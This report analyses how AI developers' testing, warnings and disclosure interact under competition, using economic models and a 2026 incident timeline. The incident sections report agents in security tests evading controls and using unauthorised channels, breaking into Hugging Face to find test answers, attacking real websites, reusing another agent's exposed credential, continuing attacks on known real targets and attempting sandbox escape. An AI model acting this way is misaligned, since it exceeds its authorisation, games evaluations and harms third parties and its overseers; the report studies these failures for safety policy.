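A developer that decides to warn its rivals still has to convince them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes two AI labs that each have a private way of detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning may not persuade the other lab, because the sender would gain if its rival slowed down.

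The running example shows how much suspicion it takes to spoil a warning. Suppose the risk is identical, the prior is 0.2 and one firm has run the usual test. If it has a null result, it expects 0.41 if its rival also releases and 0.82 if it has the market to itself. It could therefore profit by claiming to have found and repaired a serious flaw that its rival's model still has. The rival's response depends on how likely it thinks such a bluff is:

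| Chance that the firm would warn without having found a failure | Rival's estimate of the risk after a warning | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Holds back |
| 25% | 0.45 | Holds back |
| 50% | 0.30 | Releases |
| 100% | 0.20 | Releases |

If the rival puts the chance of a bluff above 43%, it ignores the warning, even though a real one would prove that its model was unsafe.

Firms can also mislead their rivals with genuine evidence. Three alarming transcripts suggest a much more common problem if they come from 10 test runs than if they come from 10,000. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that when labs select evidence to make a danger look more severe, they can undermine trust in the evidence they share.

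It also finds that a warning is most credible to rivals that are close to verifying it themselves. In the example, suppose the rival may be able to expose a bluff, and the bluffer would lose 0.41 if exposed and gain 0.41 if not. Bluffing is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one half. Rivals with similar models and tests have more reason to believe the firm because they could soon check its claim. Rivals that are far behind can't check it, though they may need the warning more. The paper also proposes a simple way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that addresses the danger of a model secretly scheming against its developers.

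### Why a convincing warning may not be enough

Labs may refuse to act even on evidence they believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position in the race.

A firm with a liability of 2 will hold back at any risk above one third if it loses nothing else by doing so. If it would also lose a market position worth 0.8 by holding back alone, it will proceed until the risk is above 0.6. If a warning raised both firms' estimates of the risk to 0.45, they would be willing to hold back together, but neither would do so first.

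*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how bad a larger one could be. In its model, a disaster harms the leading firm and its rival equally, so a higher estimate of the harm doesn't change which position a firm prefers. A warning shot can even speed up the race if each firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a firm puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it goes first and 20% if its rival does. Going first then lowers the firm's expected harm by a tenth of the harm a disaster would do. If a warning shot doubles the firm's estimate of that harm, it also doubles this reason to hurry.

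This argument depends on the assumption that one of the firms will go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, and a greater risk of disaster helps to restrain them. Whether an alarming result slows developers may therefore depend on whether they think a joint slowdown is possible.

### When it pays to test and publish

Silence protects a firm only while others think it may have nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell contrast their model with one by Sanford Grossman, in which buyers know that every firm knows its own quality. In Grossman's model, the best of the silent firms gains by revealing what it knows, then the next best does, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Leading AI developers tell the public that they test their models, so customers have less reason to assume that a silent developer doesn't know the risks.

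The pressure to disclose has limits. Hotz and Xiao find that a firm with a good product may keep its quality secret even when disclosure is free, because informing customers can set off a price war. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that a small group of naive customers, who always assume a product is safe, weakens firms' incentive to disclose. Many users of AI products may resemble these customers, while a bank or a hospital is more likely to ask for evidence before signing a contract.

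Customers would have to value that evidence highly to make up for the profit lost to a new competitor. In the shared market with a risk of 0.4, the tester loses half the market by publishing a null result. The profit from a safe model would have to rise from 1 to about 1.67 to offset that loss. At a risk of 0.2, the rival releases anyway, so the tester gains from publishing if customers will pay even slightly more for a tested model.

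Buyers will pay more only if they believe a developer's results. According to Stahl and Strausz (2017), sellers who can't credibly show their products' quality create demand for independent certifiers. A developer with good results may therefore invite outsiders to check them. Outside checks would also make the developer's warnings harder for rivals to dismiss.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company can make rivals more willing to cooperate by giving them information that makes it seem more likely to cooperate itself. Trust can then build on itself, but it can also unravel in the same way. If a developer regularly publishes results that embarrass it, rivals have less reason to suspect that its warnings are bluffs. If a rival came to put the chance of a bluff at 25% instead of 50%, the developer's next warning would raise the rival's estimate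 of the risk to 0.45 instead of 0.30. The rival would then hold back, unless it expected to lose its place in the market by doing so.

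## How developers have responded to rivals' tests and failures

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. None of the companies had intended this. The dates in their accounts partly show how one firm's failure led others to look for their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

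The first case to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The models, running as agents, got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face from about 10 to 13 July while looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

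Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement may have helped the staff recognise what they had found, but OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation.

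OpenAI could have learned of the problem much earlier. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and one of its teams noticed such behaviour around then. In early July, other staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the leaders of that response didn't know the significance of what the first team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. The first team's findings were of little use because they didn't reach the people deciding whether to continue testing.

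### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review was a response to OpenAI's incident. Staff examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They saw signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

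Anthropic's search is the clearest evidence from 2026 that one developer's failure led another to look harder for problems. This evidence depends on Anthropic's description of its own motives, and customers or officials may also have been asking questions by then. But Anthropic started within two days and searched for the same kind of event that OpenAI had just reported, so a coincidence is unlikely.

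Anthropic knew where to look because of OpenAI's failure, but the incidents it found had a different cause. OpenAI's models had forced their way past a barrier, while Anthropic's had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the company supplying the test knew about. Anthropic's models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, though it has an obvious interest in that judgement.

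The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. If the staff had read 1,000 runs at random, they would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six, or 36% if they had read 10,000. Even reading a random half of the runs would have given them only a 23% chance of finding all three incidents. Anthropic had done the testing months earlier, but it learned about these failures only when it searched the records for them.

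### One supplier and four developers

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved tests from Irregular, a company that tests leading developers' models on simulated computer networks it builds. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test and attacked a real website (OpenAI, 2026). This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

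Meta and Google had used the same tests. Irregular said that the breaches all came from the same issue and that it had told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Developer and case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
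| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | Its own security alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July | Its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Before late July | 29 July | From Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Before late July | Late July | From Irregular | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | From Irregular | 18 September |

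The dates suggest that Anthropic's review led to the discoveries at the other three companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports this, since it says Irregular contained the problem after working on it with one customer. Irregular might still have found the other cases without Anthropic's review, because OpenAI's announcement could also have prompted a search.

The news therefore travelled from one developer to a rival, then to their common supplier, and then to the supplier's other customers. This resembles the star-shaped networks described earlier, except that the supplier at the centre develops no competing model and so has less reason to keep findings from the others.

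In the scenario behind most of these cases, Irregular had given a fictional company the same name as a real website. One of Anthropic's models and one of OpenAI's each attacked the real company. Meta's model did much the same, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and so did Google's Gemini. Developers that buy tests from the same firm can thus share its mistakes, which had previously been only a plausible source of correlated failures.

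It is unclear how many separate failures occurred. Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. The computer scientist Alan Woodward replies in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Because the same mistake lies behind the four developers' breaches, they provide little more evidence about Irregular's test environment than one breach would. They provide more evidence about the models, which did not all react the same way when they encountered real targets.

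One of Anthropic's older models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. A newer one considered whether the target was real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third, which Anthropic had not released, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The four developers had the same fault in the environment, but the outcome depended partly on the model. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, since nobody had set them up as a comparison.

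A supplier that sees every customer's results should have the best chance of noticing a rare problem. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer whose model went through 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident, and four such developers together would have an 86% chance. But incidents from April and May went unnoticed until late July. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and it says an attack on a real target is hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design.

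### Who told the public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each made their cases public within about a week of learning about them. All three admissions came within seven days, but this doesn't prove that the first made the others easier. Irregular told the affected developers at about the same time, and each may have needed a week to check the facts. Journalists also played a part, as Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case after a news site had described it.

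Google waited about seven weeks. It confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that its safety checks had worked as intended, so it had no need to announce the matter. Google had similar news to its rivals at about the same time, so their openness was not enough to make it disclose the breaches.

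Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers, because Irregular had already warned those affected and Anthropic had published a detailed account that anyone could use. It did more harm to customers and governments, who couldn't tell for those seven weeks whether Google had found nothing, had not looked, or had chosen not to say.

### More testing, less testing and different testing

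Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records more thoroughly, but several organisations also stopped testing for a time. These included Anthropic, which suspended its cybersecurity evaluations, and Irregular, which paused its own.

In the running example, a test costs 0.2 and is worth 0.4. If the test has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that costs the developer 2, this risk adds 0.2 to the expected cost and the test is no longer worth running. News that a rival's test has gone wrong can therefore reduce testing, even though it also makes the developer more worried about its own model.

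On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute still began an evaluation that deliberately gave models internet access, to make conditions closer to a real attacker's. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

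In one of those events, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed, so one model's failure made the other's possible. This differs from two failures having a common cause, and it can happen even if the models share no weakness.

The companies also promised to test differently. Anthropic planned to monitor its test records continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously, and it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. OpenAI said it would reconsider how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access. These changes should make testing safer, but they don't necessarily lead a developer to look for more of the flaws its model may share with a rival's.

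By late September the searches had become much larger. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many were unsuccessful attempts by a model to get around its limits, and in some tests the companies had been trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

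The list of public cases continued to grow into October. The Associated Press gives dates for both the event and the disclosure in several of them:

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break into a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health statistics site | 18 June | 24 September |
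| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October |

All of these events took place before August. The disclosures that followed are evidence that people were looking harder and reporting more, but they are little evidence of whether models misbehaved more often in the autumn than in the spring. Developers were not always the first to report a case. Transluce, a research laboratory, brought the Canadian attempts to light but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, and Australia's prime minister announced the breach there.

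On 23 October, Anthropic and the UK institute published reviews of an incident in the institute's July tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the test many times from the same point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

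Replays like these put every model in the same situation, which is close to the comparison needed to estimate shared failure. By this measure, the failure was largely specific to one model. However, the institute found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks of this general kind in simulated tests.

### When two developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, a year before these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings in August.

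OpenAI tested how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions, whether users could talk them out of their safety training, how often they made up facts, and whether they would deceive people to reach a goal. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were easier to talk out of their safety training than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

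Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini would flatter users, help with misuse, or try to protect themselves or undermine supervision. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 behaved better. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, flattered users to some extent.

When a rival tests a developer's model, the developer learns about that model, so the results are useful even if the two firms' models have nothing in common. A report of the rival's tests on its own model lacks this advantage. The rival's evaluators are also less likely than the developer's own staff to overlook something the staff has already missed. The developers in the exercise used tests they had already built, which reduced the work required.

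The effects of the exercise are hard to determine. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it released that August, improved on several of the weaknesses that the tests had covered. But the model was nearly finished by the time of the tests, and OpenAI was already working on those problems. The companies described the exercise as a pilot. A single round between two volunteers can show that rivals can test each other's models, but not whether doing so regularly would lead each company to test more or to rely on the other's testing.

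### How much developers test

Researchers can't measure whether a rival's failure leads a developer to test more without knowing how much it tested before and after, and the published figures are too different to compare. Anthropic says it began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and by July 2026 it had more than 141,000 runs to review. Irregular refers to at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. Mills's sources put the total at hundreds of thousands of runs or more per company. A run may last a few minutes or many hours, and none of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the results.

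The number of incidents a developer reports is also a poor guide to how well its model behaves. Suppose one developer's model misbehaves in 1% of 500,000 test runs, and a rival's misbehaves in 5% of 50,000. If both developers find and report every incident, the first reports 5,000 and the second 2,500. The first developer looks twice as bad because it ran more tests, even though its model misbehaves less often.

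Rates can also mislead. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs, but in those tests the model could not complete its task without escaping. A rival that gave its model easier tasks could publish a lower rate without having a safer model.

A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 53%. The first seven companies to sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 69% and ranged from 50% to 83%. The scores reflect what companies chose to publish as well as what they did. They also cover many commitments besides testing, so two companies with the same score could differ greatly in how hard they look for failures.

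Published reports are especially poor evidence about a developer that stays silent. Until September 2026, public reports described three incidents involving Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests and none involving Google's, though each company's models had breached three organisations.

### What drug companies do after a rival's failure

Drug development offers better data, because companies register their trials and there are many projects to compare. In a 2021 study cited by Bobtcheff and colleagues, Joshua Krieger used a difference-in-differences design. He measured how the rate at which firms gave up projects changed after a competitor's failure, and compared this with the change for similar projects that the news did not concern.

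Firms reacted most strongly when a rival's failed drug was for the same disease and used similar technology. In those cases, they became more than twice as likely to end their own project.

The running example can produce both the drug companies' reaction, which was to give up, and Anthropic's, which was to search. Suppose a developer estimates its own risk at 0.1, which is too low to justify a test that costs 0.2, so it plans to release without testing. Then a rival's model turns out to be unsafe. The table shows what a test is worth after that news, with and without the option to repair a failure for 0.5 once the test has located it.

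| Risk correlation ρ | Own risk after the rival's failure | Value of a test, if repair is impossible | Value of a test, if repair costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.29 |

If the developer can't repair its model, it starts testing when the correlation is between about 0.04 and 0.48. Above that range, it holds the model back without testing, because a clean result would no longer reassure it enough to make the test worthwhile. If it can repair the failure, it tests at every correlation in the table except zero.

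Companies can rarely repair a drug that doesn't work, and two drugs that work the same way are likely to fail together, so it makes sense to abandon a drug when a similar one fails. By contrast, Anthropic could quickly close an open internet connection once it knew about the problem. This suggests that AI developers will respond to a rival's failure by testing more if they could fix that kind of failure, and by delaying if they couldn't.

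Krieger's study would be hard to repeat with AI developers because there are only a few leading firms, they all hear the same news on the same day, and they don't register their tests. Krieger could compare projects close to a failure with projects far from it, but a failure as prominent as the attack on Hugging Face affects every comparable developer. His study also measured whether firms stopped, but not whether they ran more tests first.

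### Falling behind in a race

In a laboratory, researchers can vary conditions that they can't control in the industry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of people raced to develop AI. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

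In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they were level. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The player who finished behind faced no such risk.

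Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, also did not predict how they played.

The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected total over nine rounds, the average race length, against a rival who always plays Safe.

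| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single Unsafe round is enough to win, and even at the highest maximum risk it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The rival gets less than 9 points unless it catches up, so each player has strong reasons to get slightly ahead and to keep the other from doing so.

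Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis. Those who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If the player had just played Unsafe, the same estimates imply that being ahead slightly increased those odds. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so other experiments would need to confirm them.

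The experiment bears on whether people match a rival's caution, as some of the firms in Hellwig and Veldkamp's model want to do, but not on how much people choose to learn about a risk. Participants knew the risk from the start and were offered no test, and one player's setback neither harmed the other nor gave evidence about the other's risk. Participants tended to follow their opponents, though partly because the prize rules put anyone who fell behind at a disadvantage. A developer under similar pressure might copy a rival's haste without first finding out whether it was safe.

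Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react very differently to an opponent's moves, and some could state the rules but lost track of the score. These simulated players are a poor substitute for human participants, and an even worse one for a company deciding how much to test.

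## Rules and joint arrangements that change how much is learned

Developers can agree to share what they learn, or pay for tests together. Governments can test models themselves, require developers to test them, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. All of these change what a developer gains from its own testing, and some lead developers to test less.

### The leading developers' agreement to share

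Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit (Meserole, 2026). All six have signed an agreement to tell one another about some of the dangers they find, though sharing is voluntary (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

The firms signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and "capabilities of concern". The last group includes skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

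Outsiders know little about how the firms use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange works. The warnings that developers are known to have acted on in July 2026 came from OpenAI's public announcement and from Irregular, though the forum may have passed some on too.

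All three kinds of information are bad news. A member that hears nothing about a possible failure can't tell whether the others looked for it, so their silence is less reassuring than a published null result. Members could therefore learn more from one another by also listing the tests they have run, including those that found nothing.

Frontier Model Forum slides distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells a government authority about an event after it happens. Rivals learn from such a report only if the authority passes it on. In an issue brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that developers could also voluntarily brief agencies on preliminary findings from their own tests, and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing.

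### What a promise to share does to testing

Promising to share its results can make learning more attractive to a firm, because its rivals will respond to what it finds. Ganuza and Jansen (2009), in *Too Much Information Sharing?*, study two firms that choose how much to produce without knowing their own costs. If the price falls by one for each unit of output and each firm's cost has a variance of 1, learning its cost is worth 0.25 to a firm if it keeps the answer secret and 0.44 if it has promised to share it.

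The difference arises because a firm that discovers its costs are low will expand, and a rival that knows this will produce less, leaving the firm more of the market. If learning costs 0.3, firms therefore learn only if they share. Consumers gain 0.11 when both firms learn and share, and nothing when neither learns. They would gain 0.25 if both firms learned in secret, but neither firm would do so at that cost.

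In this model, one firm's cost can't be used to predict the other's. When firms share a risk, though, a rival can use one firm's result in its own decision. The next table assumes that two AI developers sell in the same market and decide at the same time whether to release. The prior risk is 0.4, the liability is 2 and a test catches 75% of failures.

| Risk | What the rival does | Value of own test, if results are private | Value of own test, if firms share results |
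|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Doesn't test | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Independent | Tests | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Identical | Doesn't test | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Tests | 0.125 | 0.075 |

A promise to share test results makes no difference when the firms' risks are independent. When the risks are identical, the promise lowers the value of a firm's own test whether or not its rival tests. If the rival doesn't test, a good result from the firm leads the rival to enter the market. If the rival does test, the firm can read the rival's result without paying for its own test.

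Sharing test results may still leave both firms better off. If both test an identical risk, each earns 0.275 before testing costs when they share and 0.125 when they don't, because sharing keeps each firm from releasing a model that the other has rejected. But a firm that reads its rival's result without testing would earn 0.20. A second test would add only 0.075 to that, so neither firm would pay 0.2 for it.

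### Paying for tests together

Firms can deal with this free riding by sharing costs as well as results. Suppose again that the two firms sell in separate markets and face an identical risk. Without cost sharing, they run one test, although two would give the pair its highest payoff. If they split the cost of every test equally, the second test costs each firm 0.1 and is worth 0.15 to each, so both want it. A third would also cost each firm 0.1 but would be worth only 0.04 to each, so they stop at two, and each ends up with 0.35.

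A firm may refuse such a deal if it expects its rival to test anyway, because it would get 0.40 by relying on the rival and only 0.35 by sharing the cost. The firms could avoid this problem by agreeing before they know who would otherwise test, when each expects only 0.32 without a deal. Or the firm that would have tested alone could pay more than half. With a total cost of 0.4, both firms would be better off than with one test if that firm paid 0.275 and the other paid 0.125.

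An equal split of the cost can also fail when one firm is smaller. Suppose the smaller firm has half as much at stake as the larger, so the second test is worth 0.075 to it and 0.15 to the larger firm. Their combined benefit exceeds the test's cost of 0.2, but the smaller firm won't pay half of that cost, 0.1. It would pay a third, which matches its share of the benefit.

Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Information Acquisition, signaling and learning in duopoly*, examine a trade association that pays for research on behalf of two competing firms. The association buys more research than the firms would buy separately, because it counts the benefit of each firm's knowledge to the other, but usually still less than would be best for society. When the two products are closely related, the association's research makes consumers worse off. Competing AI models are often close substitutes, so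 this is a reason for caution about joint research, though the research in the paper concerns each firm's own costs and not a danger to the public.

Joint funding also doesn't make developers account for harm to people outside the agreement, so even developers that cooperate perfectly can test too little. If the two developers sell in the same market, they split the profit and the liability. A second pooled test is then worth only 0.15 to the pair, so they would run just one. If an unsafe release does total harm of 8, of which the firms bear 2, the second test would prevent 0.6 in expected harm.

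### When someone else runs the tests

A government institute could look for shared failures and publish what it finds. Whether this adds to private testing depends on how worried the firms already are and when they see the result. The table uses the earlier example of two firms in separate markets with an identical risk and a test cost of 0.2.

| Prior risk | Private tests without a public one | Private tests if firms decide before the public result | Private tests if firms see the public result first |
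|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One | None | None |
| 0.4 | One | None | One, after a null result |
| 0.6 | None or two | One | One, after a null result |

At a risk of 0.2, the public test replaces the private one. At 0.6, it gives one firm a reason to test, because a second test is worth more than the first. At 0.4, the effect depends on when the institute publishes. After a public null result, another test is worth 0.21, just above its cost, so the firms test more if the institute publishes early than if it publishes late.

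A public test can be useful even when it replaces a private one. If ten firms each hope another will test, there is a 30% chance that none does, and a public test removes that chance. But governments may have cheaper ways to increase testing. With two firms and a risk of 0.4, a subsidy of 0.06 per private test would lead both to test, at a public cost of 0.12. A public test costs 0.2 and, if it comes too late to influence the firms, leaves them with only one result between them.

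Firms could claim subsidies for tests that detect very few faults. The government would have to check what the tests can detect, perhaps by planting known faults in a trial model.

Laws can also require developers to test. As Felstead notes, the European Union's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report on them. A duty like this stops each firm from leaving the testing to the other. In the example, both would test, and their joint payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

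That assumes the two tests have independent errors. If the law led both firms to buy the same test from the same evaluator, the second test might add nothing, and their joint payoff would then fall to 0.4. Irregular's faulty scenario, which affected four developers, shows how this can happen. An evaluator that works for several firms can pass warnings between them, which is a good reason to use one, but a developer would still need some tests from elsewhere. The same applies to the outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing inside each company.

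### Why the right liability doesn't stop a race

The liability that Choi and colleagues recommend for a monopolist also works for two firms that act as one. In the earlier example, where consumers gain 1 from a safe model and an unsafe one does harm of 4, that liability is 2. Society then gains or loses exactly twice as much as the firms do in every outcome, so the firms prefer the same outcome as society.

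Competing firms don't act as one, even when liability is set correctly. In the earlier race-to-the-bottom example, with an identical risk of 0.37, a 95% test and a first-mover share of 70%, both firms release immediately, although both would earn more by waiting. Society gets 1.04 instead of 1.12.

A higher liability could outweigh the advantage of being first. In this example, waiting becomes the only equilibrium when liability is above about 2.4. But if the first firm kept 80% of the market, liability would have to be above 2.7, and a court is unlikely to know that share in advance. A liability of 2.7 would also make a developer with no rivals too cautious. In this model, such a developer should release immediately at any risk below about 0.34, but it would do so only below 0.28.

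Choi and colleagues therefore suggest that governments reduce the first-mover advantage or make AI systems less alike. Supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, would give customers alternatives to the first firm's product. Giving academics more computing power and data would encourage different approaches.

A more varied industry has fewer simultaneous failures, but each firm learns less from its rivals' tests and has to do more of its own. Open-weight models could make firms' risks more correlated if many firms built their products on the same one.

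### Requiring approval before release

How liability affects a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, as summarised by Choi and colleagues, argue that a standard tax on the harm developers do to others can't produce the best outcome, because the regulator doesn't know what each developer believes. They propose a two-stage policy that first governs experiments with a model and then its release to the public.

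The running example shows why a single charge fails. Suppose one developer estimates the risk at 0.05 and another at 0.4, and a test costs 0.2.

| Liability | Developer that puts the risk at 0.05 | Developer that puts the risk at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Releases untested (test worth 0.08) | Tests (test worth 0.40) |
| 4.5 | Releases untested (test worth 0.17) | Holds back untested (test worth 0.15) |
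| 6 | Tests (test worth 0.23) | Holds back untested (test worth 0) |

No level of liability by itself leads both developers to test their models. A liability high enough to make the optimistic developer look for failures makes the other developer give up on its model without finding out whether it is safe. Both developers test when a liability of 2 is combined with a rule that nobody may release an untested model.

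The optimist would still value the test at only 0.08 and have to pay 0.2 for it, so it would look for the cheapest test the rule allows. The regulator would therefore need to choose the test or have someone other than the optimist run it. The rule for experiments could also limit how many people a trial exposes to harm, since Guerreiro and colleagues found that developers tend to test on too many users.

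### Whether firms or regulators should investigate

An approval rule requires developers to produce evidence before release. A government could instead let products onto the market and investigate them there. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus compare the two approaches in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The more it puts into investigation, the more likely it is to learn the truth, but the less likely it is to complete the product. If the firm's investigation reveals nothing, a regulator can pay to investigate once the product is on the market.

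The party that gives up less by investigating should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues would leave aircraft mainly to regulators, because diverting money and specialists would badly slow innovation and regulators already know how to assess the harms. They would leave digital platforms mainly to firms. For gene editing, they suggest sharing the work, since firms depend on scarce specialists and regulators lack expertise. Advanced AI looks most like gene editing in both respects.

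But the rules that lead a regulator to investigate well can remove the firm's reason to investigate. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to consumers, and its harm is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The expected harm is 2.5, more than the product's total value of 2, so the regulator should ban it unless someone shows that the harm is only 1. The regulator can fine the firm up to its whole profit and counts the fine as a gain to consumers.

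If someone shows that the harm is 1, society gains 1 from allowing the product. The regulator ignores profits, so it gains only the fine. It will investigate as much as it should only if the fine is 1. But a fine of 1 takes the firm's entire profit, so the firm gains nothing by showing that its product is relatively safe. With a fine of 0.5, the firm can gain by investigating, but the regulator gains only half as much as society.

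When the expected harm is smaller than the product's value, the firm has even less reason to investigate. The regulator should allow the product if the harm is unknown, so evidence could only lead to a fine or a ban. Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm does not investigate under any combination of fines, bans and budgets that makes the regulator's decisions efficient.

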